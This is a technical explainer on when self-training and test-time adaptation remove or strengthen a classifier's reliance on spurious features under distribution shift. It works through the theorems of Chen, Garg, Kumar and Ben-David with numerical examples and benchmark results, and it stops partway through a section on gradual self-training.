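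### The two theorems

Theorem 3.1 makes four assumptions:

- **A decently accurate start.** The source classifier's average loss on the target is below a small constant, which depends on the shape of the data.
- **Limited initial use of the spurious features.** The signal weights have a length of at least 0.5, out of a total of 1, and the noise variance σ² is at most about 0.03. Some data distributions require it to be smaller still.
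- **Separated classes.** Some classifier that uses only the signal features also has an average loss below that constant, so the classes lie well apart on either side of its boundary.
- **No isolated clusters.** The signal features come from a mixture of groups. Along any direction, each group has a single peak that is neither too wide nor too sharp.

The last assumption prevents a small group of examples with signals near zero from outweighing the rest. As σ shrinks, the push towards less noise from an example with a signal of 3 fades in proportion to σ, but the push towards more noise from an example at exactly zero hardly fades. A tight cluster at zero, however small, would therefore eventually outweigh the other examples. If the signals are instead spread smoothly across zero, fewer of them are comparable in size to the noise as σ shrinks, so both pushes fade together.

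A cluster of extremely confident examples also helps little, because its loss is already almost zero. When the noise falls from 1 to 0.5, it takes about 7,500 examples with a signal of 10 to offset one undecided example.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the length of w₂ below any chosen ε. Each step preserves the assumptions and shrinks w₂ by at least a constant factor, so the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabelled examples required for the guarantee grows with 1/ε⁴, so making ε ten times smaller adds a fixed number of steps but requires 10,000 times as many examples.

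Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues does not bound the final accuracy on the target, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out. For example, a model that ignores the background in an image can still misclassify the animal.

Theorem 3.2 does establish the final accuracy, but for a simpler case in which the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class, and the two class means are equally far from zero on opposite sides. If the source classifier's error on the target distribution is below a given limit, self-training converges to the most accurate classifier possible, which puts all its weight on the signal.

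### How accurate is "decently accurate"?

The proofs set much stricter limits than the phrase suggests. If every feature in Theorem 3.2 has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the weights have length 1, the formula requires an initial target error of at most 0.6%. No other choice of standard deviation or weight length raises the limit above 0.8%.

Theorem 3.1 is even stricter. For two equally common Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1, the constants in the appendix require an average loss below 10⁻¹². The centre of each class would have to be more than 28 standard deviations from the boundary, so self-training would have almost no errors to correct.

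Self-training can work far outside these limits. In the paper's artificial Gaussian test, it reduced the source classifier's weights on two spurious features from 0.33 each to zero. The starting weights gave a noise variance of about 0.22, seven times the limit in Theorem 3.1. Even the best classifier for this problem is wrong 2.5% of the time, so no starting classifier could have met the limit in Theorem 3.2.

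This test was easy because all its features had the same spread within each class. Rescaling the weights then keeps the overall spread of the scores constant, and the model can lower its loss only by moving weight to the signal, so any starting accuracy better than chance is enough. Real features differ in spread, so the starting accuracy a real problem requires could lie anywhere between these extremes.

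### The 2020 experiments

Chen and colleagues also tested small neural networks on images, where the signal and the spurious feature are not separate inputs.

| Task | Target accuracy before | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from celebrity photos (CelebA) | 81% | 88% |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, 0.95 correlation | 82% | 91% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, 0.97 correlation | 72% | 67% |

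In the CelebA task, the source contained 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair colour predicted gender perfectly. The target had 57,000 unlabelled photos with the dataset's original mix of hair colours. In a random sample of the photos whose predictions self-training corrected, most showed blond women, men who were not blond, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles. A classifier that relies on hair colour would misclassify these photos.

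During self-training, the model also kept training on the labelled source photos, which the theorems do not cover. Training on the source photos probably did not cause the improvement by itself, because hair colour gives the right answer on every one of them. The target photos also depart from the theory, because they keep whatever correlation the original dataset has between hair colour and gender.

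For the ten-class digits, the researchers coloured MNIST images by dividing each image's brightness between two colour channels. In the source, each image had a 95% chance of getting a colour from a narrow range specific to its digit, and otherwise got a random colour. In the target, every image had a random colour. The network trained on about 20,000 labelled source images and then self-trained on 30,000 unlabelled target images, which cut its error rate from 18% to 9%.

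At a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.95, self-training lowered the source classifier's target accuracy, from 72% to 67%, rather than raising it. The source classifier was 98% accurate on held-out source images, so its source accuracy did not reveal the problem. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since self-training ran for 300 passes over the data in the successful case and 50 in this one. But the difference in length does not explain the failure, because the model was already worse after 50 passes.

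### Did the scores change as predicted?

Accuracy could rise for other reasons, so Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism directly on the two-class task, which separates digits 0–4 from 5–9. They randomly recoloured each of 10,000 test images 1,000 times and recorded the mean and spread of the network's scores before and after self-training. The theory predicts that the mean keeps its sign and moves further from zero, while the spread shrinks.

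All three predictions held for 9,251 of the images, or 93%. The figure varies a lot with what happened to the image:

| Prediction before → after | Images | Behaved as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 9,286 | 95% |
| Wrong → right | 349 | 78% |
| Wrong → wrong | 279 | 54% |
| Right → wrong | 86 | 52% |

Most of the 93% comes from images that the network already classified correctly. The 349 corrected images are a better test of whether the mechanism explains the improvement, and 78% of them fit it. The theory also accounts for about half of the new mistakes. In those cases the mean score was already on the wrong side of zero, and the network had been right only because of the image's particular colour.

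This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in a small network, but it does not show that the theorem's assumptions hold there. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper objected that the experiments never check the assumed distributions.

### When the correlation persists in the target

Both theorems assume that the spurious feature is independent of the label in the target domain. Otherwise the feature carries some information about the label, and self-training may not remove the model's reliance on it.

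Suppose a correctly classified photo has a signal of 3, and the background raises the score by 0.5 when it agrees with the label and lowers it by 0.5 when it disagrees. The loss is 0.030 when they agree and 0.082 when they disagree, compared with 0.050 for a model that ignores the background. If backgrounds agree with labels half the time, the average loss is 0.056, so dropping the background lowers it. If they agree 90% of the time, the average is 0.035, so keeping the background gives a lower loss.

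The break-even point in this example is 62% agreement. It approaches 50% as the background's influence on the score shrinks, so even a weak correlation can keep the model slightly reliant on the background.

Keeping the spurious feature may be the right choice for average accuracy. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that an unstable feature often provides extra information about the label, so a model would be more accurate if it could adjust its use of that feature to the new domain. The paper's method uses predictions from stable features to learn this adjustment without target labels. It finds the best classifier for the new domain if it has enough unlabelled data and certain conditions hold. But a feature that helps on average can still cause errors for the people or animals that do not fit the pattern, such as a cow on sand.

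### Deep networks and later tests

The theorems also assume fixed features, so they do not cover deep networks that change their features during self-training. They take the source classifier as given and do not show whether source training would produce a good enough one. Garg and colleagues later studied a toy model in which the spurious feature predicts every source label, so even unlimited source data does not produce the best target classifier.

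Later experiments with larger networks have been less encouraging. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested Tent, a standard method that minimises entropy on test images as they arrive. They grouped the test images by class and spurious feature, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Tent reduced this accuracy from 20.1% to 9.0% on coloured digits, and from 62.9% to 55.0% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos whose backgrounds predict the type of bird in the training data.

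Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.8% to 83.6%, so the decline was not visible in the overall figure. The 2020 experiments reported only overall accuracy and could have missed a similar decline. The network also started at 82% on Waterbirds, the same accuracy as in the successful ten-class digit experiment. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the starting network is good enough for every group.

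Confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that in the worst Waterbirds group, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. Maps of the image regions the network relied on showed that it depended more on the background in confident mistakes than in confident correct answers. In the theory's terms, a large score can come from a large w₂·x₂ as well as from a strong signal.

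To fix this, they cut each image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the bird's shape but keeps local colours and textures. They train only on confident predictions whose confidence drops substantially after shuffling, since these depended on the shape. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.9% to 73.9% on Waterbirds and from 20.1% to 67.4% on coloured digits. This fits the theory, in which examples with a strong signal are the ones that push the model away from the spurious feature.

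Chen and colleagues advise practitioners to self-train on large, diverse unlabelled datasets. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that diversity can hurt when the model supplying the labels is biased. They used a weak pretrained model to label images for a stronger one, kept both models' features fixed, and varied the share of images in which the spurious correlation does not hold.

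More balanced unlabelled data helped the student when the teacher had trained on balanced data. When the teacher had learned the correlation, the student still outperformed the teacher if the unlabelled data had the same imbalance as the teacher's training data, but this advantage shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. A biased teacher is most often wrong on images that break the correlation, so adding more of these images adds more wrong labels.

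Their theory, which covers regression, gives a similar result. If the teacher and student represent the spurious feature in unrelated ways, the student's error from the spurious correlation grows with the square of the difference between the two imbalances. A large enough difference can make the student worse than its teacher, even with unlimited pseudo-labels.

This does not contradict the 2020 theorem, because Liu and colleagues use a fixed teacher that labels the data once. The theorem's procedure relabels the data after every step, so a label can change as the noise in the score shrinks. The theorem also assumes that the initial teacher is not heavily biased. The advice to collect diverse data is therefore safest when the source model already relies mainly on the signal.

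## When does self-training strengthen reliance on a spurious feature?

Self-training can also increase a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. The loss that Chen and colleagues study has several local minima that use the spurious features, and they construct two examples in which training makes the classifier use them more. Their assumptions about the starting classifier and the shape of the data rule out both examples.

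### Two constructed failures

In Example 3.1, the classifier gives the signal feature no weight, so its target scores depend only on the spurious feature. Increasing the spurious weight moves these scores further from zero, which lowers the loss. The pseudo-labels also depend only on the spurious feature, which is unrelated to the true label in the target. The gradient on the signal weight is therefore exactly zero, and the weight stays at zero throughout training. Such a classifier is right only half the time on the target, so a reasonably accurate source classifier would avoid this case.

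Example 3.2 shows that self-training can increase the weight on a spurious feature even when average accuracy is high. For instance, suppose the signal contributes 10 to the score, in the correct direction, on 99% of target examples and nothing on the other 1%. The classifier is about 99.5% accurate, since it guesses on the 1%. If the standard deviation of the spurious noise rises from 0.5 to 1, the loss on an example without signal falls from 0.70 to 0.52, while the loss on an example with signal rises only from 0.00005 to 0.00007. The average loss falls from 0.0070 to 0.0053, so training increases the spurious weight.

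Accuracy would hardly change at this stage, because noise of that size almost never outweighs a signal of 10. A collection of animal photos could have this shape if most animals were fully visible, a few were completely hidden, and almost none were partly visible. Chen and colleagues' assumption of no isolated clusters rules out this shape, because it guarantees examples on which the model is only partly confident and the loss is still large enough to push it away from the spurious feature.

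### Starting from a biased source classifier

Chen and colleagues take the starting classifier as given, whereas Garg and colleagues derive it by training on source data in which the spurious correlation is perfect. In their model, the signal is +γ for one class and −γ for the other in both domains, where γ is called the margin. Each of the d spurious features equals the label, +1 or −1, in the source but is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in the target.

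Source training weights the signal and the combined spurious features in the ratio γ to √d. In the paper's running example, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and d is 20, so the combined spurious features get about nine times the weight of the signal. The resulting classifier is 100% accurate on the source but 52% accurate on the target, no matter how much source data it is trained on. Its pseudo-labels match the sign of the combined spurious features on 98% of target examples.

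Self-training then uses the same loss and rescaling as in Chen and colleagues' analysis. According to the formal theorem in the paper's appendix, there are two guaranteed outcomes:

- If σ is at least 1 and γ is at most 1/(2√σ), target accuracy falls to 50%.
- If γ is at least σ, target accuracy rises to 100%.

The running example satisfies the failure condition but lies exactly on its boundary. The main text informally states the condition as γ < 1/2σ, which is easy to read as half the spread. That reading agrees with the appendix when σ is 1 but not for larger spreads. With σ = 4, half the spread is 2, but the appendix guarantees failure only up to γ = 0.25 and success only from γ = 4, leaving a wide gap. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that simplifications in the proof make the failure condition looser than necessary.

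### Why the outcome flips

The update equations in the proof show what happens inside the gap. Let a be the weight on the signal and b the weight on the combined spurious features. A target example with true label y has the score

s = aγy + bσz,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. A gradient step changes each weight by the average product of its feature and the pseudo-label, with confident examples counting less. If the score is mostly noise, the pseudo-label's correlation with each feature is proportional to that feature's contribution to the score. The signal weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to γ²a, and the spurious weight at a rate proportional to σ²b.

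Rescaling keeps only the ratio of the two weights, so the weight that grows faster relative to its size gains influence. If the model starts out relying almost entirely on the spurious features, the signal gains only if γ is greater than σ. In the running example, the spurious weight grows four times as fast in relative terms. The pseudo-labels then follow the spurious features even more closely, which strengthens those features again in the next step, until the signal weight has vanished.

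Self-training can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Once the signal determines most of the pseudo-labels, noise from the spurious features raises the average loss, and training shrinks their weight. For γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the equations give a target accuracy of about 92% at the point where the two weights grow equally fast. Self-training takes a classifier above this accuracy to 100% and one below it to 50%, so a classifier that starts at 90% would lose everything it had learned about the signal.

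This requirement is much stricter than the one in Chen and colleagues' artificial Gaussian test, where any starting classifier better than chance was enough because all the features had the same spread within each class. Here the signal does not vary within a class, so putting more weight on the spurious feature spreads out the scores and lowers the loss on examples near the boundary.

A bad start can have other causes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, finds that a shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong groups.

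### Contrastive pretraining first

Garg and colleagues propose contrastive pretraining on unlabelled data from both domains to get a better starting point. In their model, augmentation multiplies each input feature by its own random number between 0 and 1, whether or not the feature is spurious. Pretraining uses the Barlow Twins objective, which makes the learned features of two augmented versions of an input similar and requires the learned features to be uncorrelated and have equal spread.

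In the running example, pretraining favours the signal largely because of the equal-spread requirement. The combined spurious features vary far more than the signal across the pooled data, so pretraining shrinks them and stretches the signal. Garg and colleagues call this feature amplification, and their proof covers the case where the spurious features are very noisy in the target. Augmentation also makes the spurious direction harder to match between two versions of an input, which further favours the signal.

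If the signal in the running example is spread evenly over its inputs, the paper's formula for the learned features implies that a probe trained on source labels weights the signal at 0.60 times the spurious features, up from 0.11. The probe's target accuracy is then about 62%.

That is still well below 92%, but self-training now succeeds because pretraining also lowers the starting accuracy it needs. In the learned features, the signal's margin is about three times the spread of the spurious noise, compared with half the spread in the original inputs. The paper's simulations show the same order, with source training and self-training alone both close to chance, pretraining alone better, and pretraining combined with self-training nearly perfect.

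Pretraining retains some spurious features because they are highly consistent in the source half of its data. Training a probe on source labels does not discourage their use either, since they predict those labels perfectly. Only the target data show that these features are noise, and self-training can use that information once the signal is strong enough.

In these results, the learned features stay fixed during self-training. Garg and colleagues also let self-training change the features in an artificial problem, and accuracy fell more than seven percentage points below that of pretraining alone. They attribute this to the network memorising confident but wrong pseudo-labels. They added three safeguards from FixMatch: a confidence threshold, different augmentations for labelling and training, and continued training on the labelled source data. With all three, self-training improved on pretraining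 by more than 20 points, though the experiment does not show which safeguard mattered most.

### Results on eight benchmarks

In 2023, Garg and colleagues compared the methods on eight image benchmarks with a distribution shift between source and target. They trained every network from scratch, using SwAV for contrastive pretraining and FixMatch for self-training. The table gives target accuracy on four of the benchmarks and the average over all eight.

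| Benchmark | Source training only | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 20.9% | 38.0% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| Office-Home | 9.5% | 10.5% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| Average of all eight | 48.9% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 67.6% |

The combination was the most accurate method on every benchmark, but it needed target images during pretraining. When pretraining used only source images, adding self-training raised average accuracy only to about the level of ordinary contrastive pretraining.

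None of the benchmarks showed the collapse that the theory predicts when the initial model is poor. Self-training helped even on VisDA and Office-Home, where the source model was wrong on most images. FixMatch's safeguards may have prevented a collapse, or these shifts may involve less spurious correlation than the theory assumes. The results therefore support combining the two methods, but they do not test the threshold.

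The benefit of adding self-training to contrastive pretraining nearly disappeared without a distribution shift. In that comparison, the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, and only 10% of the labelled training set kept its labels. Average accuracy was 79.3% with contrastive pretraining alone and 80.1% with self-training added. When the labels come from the test distribution, the classifier can already learn from them which features are useful there, so self-training has little left to correct.

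The study compared source-trained and target-trained probes and found that pretraining improved the features themselves, while self-training mainly helped source-trained probes transfer to the target, whether or not pretraining came first. In the theoretical model, this better transfer corresponds to a classifier that stops using features that work only on the source.

### Confident predictions that do harm

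Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled test data as they arrive, often by minimising the entropy of its predictions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that existing theory offers no universal guarantee for this approach. For safety, many methods train only on confident predictions, but this doesn't help if the confidence comes from the spurious feature.

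In 2024, *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* compared five earlier methods on Waterbirds. All five lowered accuracy on the worst group, from 64.9% before adaptation to between 50.5% and 60.9%. EATA and SAR, which discard unconfident predictions, ended at 52.4% and 53.4%, slightly below Tent, which uses every prediction and ended at 54.1%. SENTRY lowered worst-group accuracy the least, while raising average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8%. All five methods also lowered worst-group accuracy on coloured digits.

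Proposition 1 of the same paper explains how confident examples can do this in a linear model. Here, an example is harmful if training on it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. Entropy minimisation raises the weight of the features that support the current prediction. This moves the average scores apart if those features are more common in the predicted class across the target data, and closer together if they are more common in the other class.

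Suppose a waterbird classifier gives equal weight to a bird's shape and to a watery background, both scored from 0 to 1. In the target data, the average shape score is 0.6 higher for waterbirds than for landbirds, but the average background score is 0.4 lower. One photo scores 0.9 for shape and 0.2 for background, and another scores 0.2 and 0.9. Both total 1.1, so the classifier is equally confident that they show waterbirds, and no confidence threshold can separate them. Training on the first photo changes the gap between the classes' average total scores in proportion to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.46. Training on the second changes it in proportion to 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.24, which is harmful because it narrows the gap.

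The paper's remedy keeps predictions that change when the image is cut into patches and shuffled, but it is only partly successful at finding good examples. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues checked the selected predictions against the true labels and found that about 60–70% were correct. On PACS, the method selected 28% of the test images, and only 15% of the test images were both selected and correct. They point out that some images can be recognised by texture or fine detail, so sensitivity to shuffling does not always indicate that a prediction is right.

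DualTTA combines the shuffling test with a second test that changes an image's style but not its content. If a prediction stays the same when the style changes but not when the image is shuffled, it is probably based on shape, so the method makes the model more confident in it. The method makes the model less confident in a prediction that shows the opposite pattern. This breaks the feedback for some mistakes, because training can now lower confidence in a pseudo-label instead of only reinforcing or ignoring it. In the DualTTA paper's comparison on four datasets, the method trains on a broader set of test images than the shuffling method and misuses a much smaller fraction of them. Both methods still depend on a guess about which changes to an image affect the signal and which affect only spurious features.

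### When the correlation persists in the unlabelled data

In the models of Chen and Garg, the spurious feature is pure noise in the target. If the feature is still correlated with the label there, the unlabelled data can introduce a bias that the teacher did not have, as in one case covered by the regression theory of Liu and colleagues.

Suppose a teacher trains on equal numbers of examples from a majority group, where a spurious correlation holds, and a minority group, where it does not. The correlation then adds nothing to the teacher's error on a balanced test set. But it adds to the student's error on that test set if the unlabelled data are imbalanced, unless the teacher and student represent the groups in the same way. This added error is about five times as large when the minority group makes up 5% of the unlabelled data as when it makes up 30%. The student can still outperform the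 teacher overall if its features filter out enough of the other noise in the teacher's labels.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the pseudo-labelled examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalises disagreement with a pseudo-label less severely than cross-entropy does. They tested this on four image datasets, with a balanced teacher and imbalanced unlabelled data, and with an imbalanced teacher and balanced unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the mean relative improvement was 7% in average accuracy and 21% in worst-group accuracy.

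Selecting confident predictions helps here, despite the evidence that such predictions can be harmful, largely because it leaves out mislabelled examples that contradict the spurious correlation. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data are balanced, the most confident subset contains fewer minority examples, which the teacher is most likely to mislabel. Keeping all the examples lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.8 points, whereas returning to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 1.0. With correct labels, the excluded minority examples would be the most useful ones for unlearning the correlation.

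## Why can direct adaptation across a large shift fail completely?

Direct adaptation means self-training on the target straight away, without data from any stage in between. After a large enough shift, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source domain can get every target example wrong, and self-training then leaves them all wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "unbounded error" because no multiple of the source loss bounds the target loss, although the error rate cannot exceed 100% and the ramp loss cannot exceed 1. In their example the source loss is 0 and the target loss is 1, so even a perfect source loss does not by itself guarantee less than 100% error on the target.

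### Example 3.1

The example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a weight vector of length at most 1. Each class contains half of the data, all at a single point. The source classifier uses x₂ as its score and ignores x₁.

| Domain | Positive examples (x₁, x₂) | Negative examples (x₁, x₂) | Score of positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) | 1/3 |
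| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) | −1/3 |

Each of the two shifts moves every example by 2/3, which is less than the margin of 1 that the weight cap encourages. The classes also stay separable, since a classifier using only x₁ is correct in all three domains.

The source classifier gives every target example the wrong pseudo-label. A student can fit these labels with zero loss, for example by using −x₁ as its score, but any student that does so misclassifies every target example. With −x₁, confidence rises from 1/3 to 1 while accuracy stays at 0%. The source classifier's labels are still correct in the intermediate domain, and any student that fits those labels with zero loss also labels the target correctly.

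The failure depends partly on an unlucky choice of source classifier. The classifier with the widest margin on the source weights both features equally and would classify the target correctly. But Kumar and colleagues point out that in a simple extension of the example, that classifier fails too.

### A rotation of 120 degrees

Suppose two tight clusters lie on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, with the positive class on the right and the negative class on the left. The widest-margin classifier has a vertical boundary through the centre, and it scores each point by its horizontal position, about +1 for the positive cluster and −1 for the negative one.

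If both clusters now rotate anticlockwise by 120 degrees, the positive cluster ends up at the upper left with a score of −0.5 and the negative cluster at the lower right with a score of +0.5, so the source classifier swaps their labels. Retraining turns the boundary 60 degrees clockwise, so that it passes midway between the clusters, and the scores move to −1 and +1. The loss on the pseudo-labels falls from 0.5 to about zero. Further rounds change nothing, which leaves the student with a clean margin but 0% accuracy.

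Four steps of 30 degrees would have kept every pseudo-label correct. After the first step, the positive cluster still scores 0.87, so its pseudo-labels are correct, and retraining turns the boundary by 30 degrees to match. The boundary is then in the same position relative to the clusters when the next step begins. For very tight clusters, a single step produces wrong pseudo-labels only if it exceeds 90 degrees.

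In Kumar and colleagues' 2020 experiments, direct adaptation barely raised accuracy, from 47.7% to 49.6% on the artificial drifting clusters and from 31.9% to 33.0% on the rotated digits. Gradual self-training reached 98.8% and 87.9%. Direct adaptation had as many unlabelled examples as gradual self-training in these two tests, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

### Two labellings of the same data

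Suppose the clusters had instead rotated 60 degrees clockwise. They would occupy the same two places as after the 120-degree rotation, but with the classes swapped. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data would be identical in both cases.

An algorithm that uses only these data must therefore treat both cases alike. Any target prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the error rates in the two cases add to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. Random guessing has an average error rate of 50% in each case. More unlabelled data cannot help, because the whole distribution of target inputs is the same in both cases.

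Self-training scores 100% after the 60-degree rotation and 0% after the 120-degree one because it labels the clusters as if they had rotated through the smaller of the possible angles. An algorithm that reversed every pseudo-label would succeed after the 120-degree rotation but fail after the 60-degree one, so a better algorithm using the same data cannot remove the problem.

Additional information can show which target cluster belongs to which class. Unlabelled data from the intermediate angles would reveal the direction of the rotation. A single labelled target example would also be enough, as would unequal class sizes, if 70% of examples were positive in both domains. For their theory of Gaussian clusters, Kumar and colleagues assume that each step moves a class centre by at most a quarter of its minimum distance from the midpoint between the classes. They note that without some such limit,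 nobody could distinguish a complete swap of the classes from no shift.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turn this argument into general results. They consider three assumptions that might make adaptation possible:

- Covariate shift holds, so the rule from input to label is the same in both domains.
- The input distributions are similar, as measured by a gap D. For any two classifiers of the chosen type, compare how often they disagree in the source and in the target; D is the largest possible difference.
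- One classifier works in both domains. Let λ be the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of that type can achieve; this assumption requires λ to be small.

Theorem 1 shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough to guarantee successful adaptation. For every algorithm without target labels and every sample size, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions but where the target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. Theorem 2 gives the same result for covariate shift and a small D. Both theorems apply even to simple classifiers, such as linear ones. When D and λ are both small, ordinary source training already works.

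The 120-degree rotation is an example of Theorem 1. A boundary turned 60 degrees anticlockwise classifies both domains correctly, so λ is zero. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both domains. But D has its maximum value of 1, because two linear classifiers can disagree on every source example and agree on every target example.

A rotation of 180 degrees gives the target the same inputs as the source, so D is zero, but it reverses every label. Any classifier that is right about a source example is wrong about the same point in the target, so λ is 1. This case violates the covariate shift assumption. For Theorem 2, Ben-David and colleagues satisfy the assumption by placing source and target inputs at alternate points along a line. Simple classifiers can hardly distinguish the two sets, so D is small, but the sets share no points, so the target labels can be anything.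 They argue that the assumption is similarly weak in realistic problems, where the same input rarely appears in both samples.

Unlabelled target data can still help under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* describes settings where a learner with a large unlabelled target sample needs only as many source labels as it would without a shift. The total sample size must still grow with the number of possible inputs.

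### Why the standard tools need overlap

The classical theory of adaptation, set out by Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits the error of a classifier on the target by

target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof, which compares the classifier with the best joint classifier. The classifier's target error is at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That disagreement rate is at most D higher on the target than on the source, and on the source it is at most the sum of their source errors.

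For the rotating clusters and a perfect source classifier, the bound gives the same answer at every angle:

| Rotation | D | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 120° | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The bound is useless even at 30 degrees, where the source classifier makes no mistakes. D depends on whether classifiers can tell the domains apart, and classifiers can easily separate two tight clusters after a small move. The theory of gradual self-training instead uses the distance the examples have moved, so it can give a guarantee for small steps.

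Other versions of the bound have the same problem. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, replaces D with the total variation distance, which is always 1 when the domains share no inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers a version that is tighter in some plausible cases, but its discrepancy term equals D for classification errors. Calculating λ also requires target labels.

Matching the domains can swap the classes here too, because rotating the target clusters forward another 60 degrees aligns them with the source clusters just as well as rotating them back 120 degrees.

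Importance weighting instead tries to make the source data resemble the target. It weights each source example by the ratio of its input's probability in the target to its probability in the source. If the domains share no inputs, every source example gets a weight of zero, leaving nothing to train on. Kumar and colleagues add that even when domains overlap, the ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose 100 independent Gaussian features each shift by half a standard deviation. The ratio averages 1 over source inputs but about 72 billion over target inputs, so a typical source sample contains almost no examples that represent the target.

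Weighting also relies on covariate shift, and Ben-David and colleagues show that weighting can fail completely when this assumption does not hold. In a version of their example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with negative labels between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive labels elsewhere. The target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, and the classifier must predict positive below some threshold and negative above it. Ordinary source training sets the threshold at 0.7 and labels the whole target negative, whereas weighting labels it all positive. If the target labels are positive, as in the source, weighting is completely right and source training is completely wrong. If they are negative, the reverse is true, even though the available data are the same in both cases.

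### Cycle Self-Training

Source labels sometimes contain enough information to reject a wrong solution, but standard self-training does not use it. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* constructs such a case. Each input has m features with values of −1, 0 or 1, and the label is x₁² − x₂². In the source, x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is nonzero 10% of the time. Every other feature is a copy of x₂, sometimes with its sign flipped, so all m − 1 rules of the form x₁² − xⱼ², with j from 2 to m, fit the source labels perfectly.

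In the target, x₁ and x₂ are nonzero half the time, and the other features copy x₁ instead. The rule x₁² − x₃² now always gives 0, which is wrong for half of the examples. Source training picks one of the m − 1 rules at random, and standard self-training then keeps it, because the rule fits its own pseudo-labels exactly. With 11 features, self-training fails 90% of the time. Choosing the rule whose features look most alike in the two domains is even less reliable, since with enough target data it almost always selects a wrong rule.

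Cycle Self-Training adds a check from the target back to the source. One classifier learns from the source labels and pseudo-labels the target data. A second classifier, which shares the first one's features, trains only on those pseudo-labels. The method then adjusts the shared features so that the second classifier also predicts the source labels correctly.

In the constructed case, a wrong rule gives every target example a pseudo-label of 0, so the second classifier learns to output 0 everywhere, which is wrong for the 18% of source examples with a nonzero label. If the target sample includes all four combinations of zero and nonzero values for x₁ and x₂, the second classifier recovers the true labels in both domains under the right rule, and only that rule minimizes the new objective. With 30 target examples, the chance of missing a combination is below 0.1%.

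The method works here because wrong pseudo-labels do not transfer back to the source. To ensure this, the paper's general theorem assumes expansion across an equal mix of source and target examples within each class, similar to the linked groups in Cai and colleagues' theory. Under this assumption, the first classifier's target error is small if the second classifier is accurate on the source, gives neighbouring inputs the same label and mostly agrees with the first classifier on the target.

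Without such links, the check can give the wrong answer. For linear classifiers on fixed inputs, it would detect the mistake in Example 3.1, because a student that fits the swapped labels gets every source example wrong. After the 120-degree rotation, however, the student trained on swapped labels gets every source example right, while one trained on the true target labels would get them all wrong.

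The 2021 experiments included VisDA, the synthetic-to-real image benchmark. During standard self-training, the error rate of the pseudo-labels kept falling, but their mix of classes stayed so far from the true one that at least 26% of the labels had to be wrong. With a ResNet-50 network, FixMatch reached 64.9% accuracy and Cycle Self-Training reached 77.5%. The reverse check accounts for only part of this gain, because Cycle Self-Training also minimises a milder form of entropy, which pushes less hard towards full confidence. Cycle Self-Training reached 70.1% with no entropy term and 74.5% with ordinary entropy. Adding the milder form to FixMatch gave 73.4%.

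## How much does the error grow over a series of small shifts?

Gradual self-training replaces one large adaptation with several small ones. It starts with a classifier trained on the source labels and self-trains it on the nearest intermediate domain. The resulting student then pseudo-labels the next domain, and the process repeats until it reaches the target. In the rotating-clusters example, four steps of 30 degrees kept every pseudo-label correct, whereas a single step of 120 degrees made them all wrong. But real classifiers start with some mistakes, and each step can add more, so it isn't obvious that many small steps beat one large one.

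### One small shift

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues limits how much the error can grow in a single step. It covers linear classifiers with a weight vector of length at most R, trained on hard labels with the ramp loss, which falls from 1 at the boundary to 0 at a score of 1 on the correct side. Let d be the largest distance any example has to move in the step, with each class matched to itself (the Wasserstein-infinity distance). The theorem requires d to be smaller than the margin 1/R and the class proportions to stay the same.

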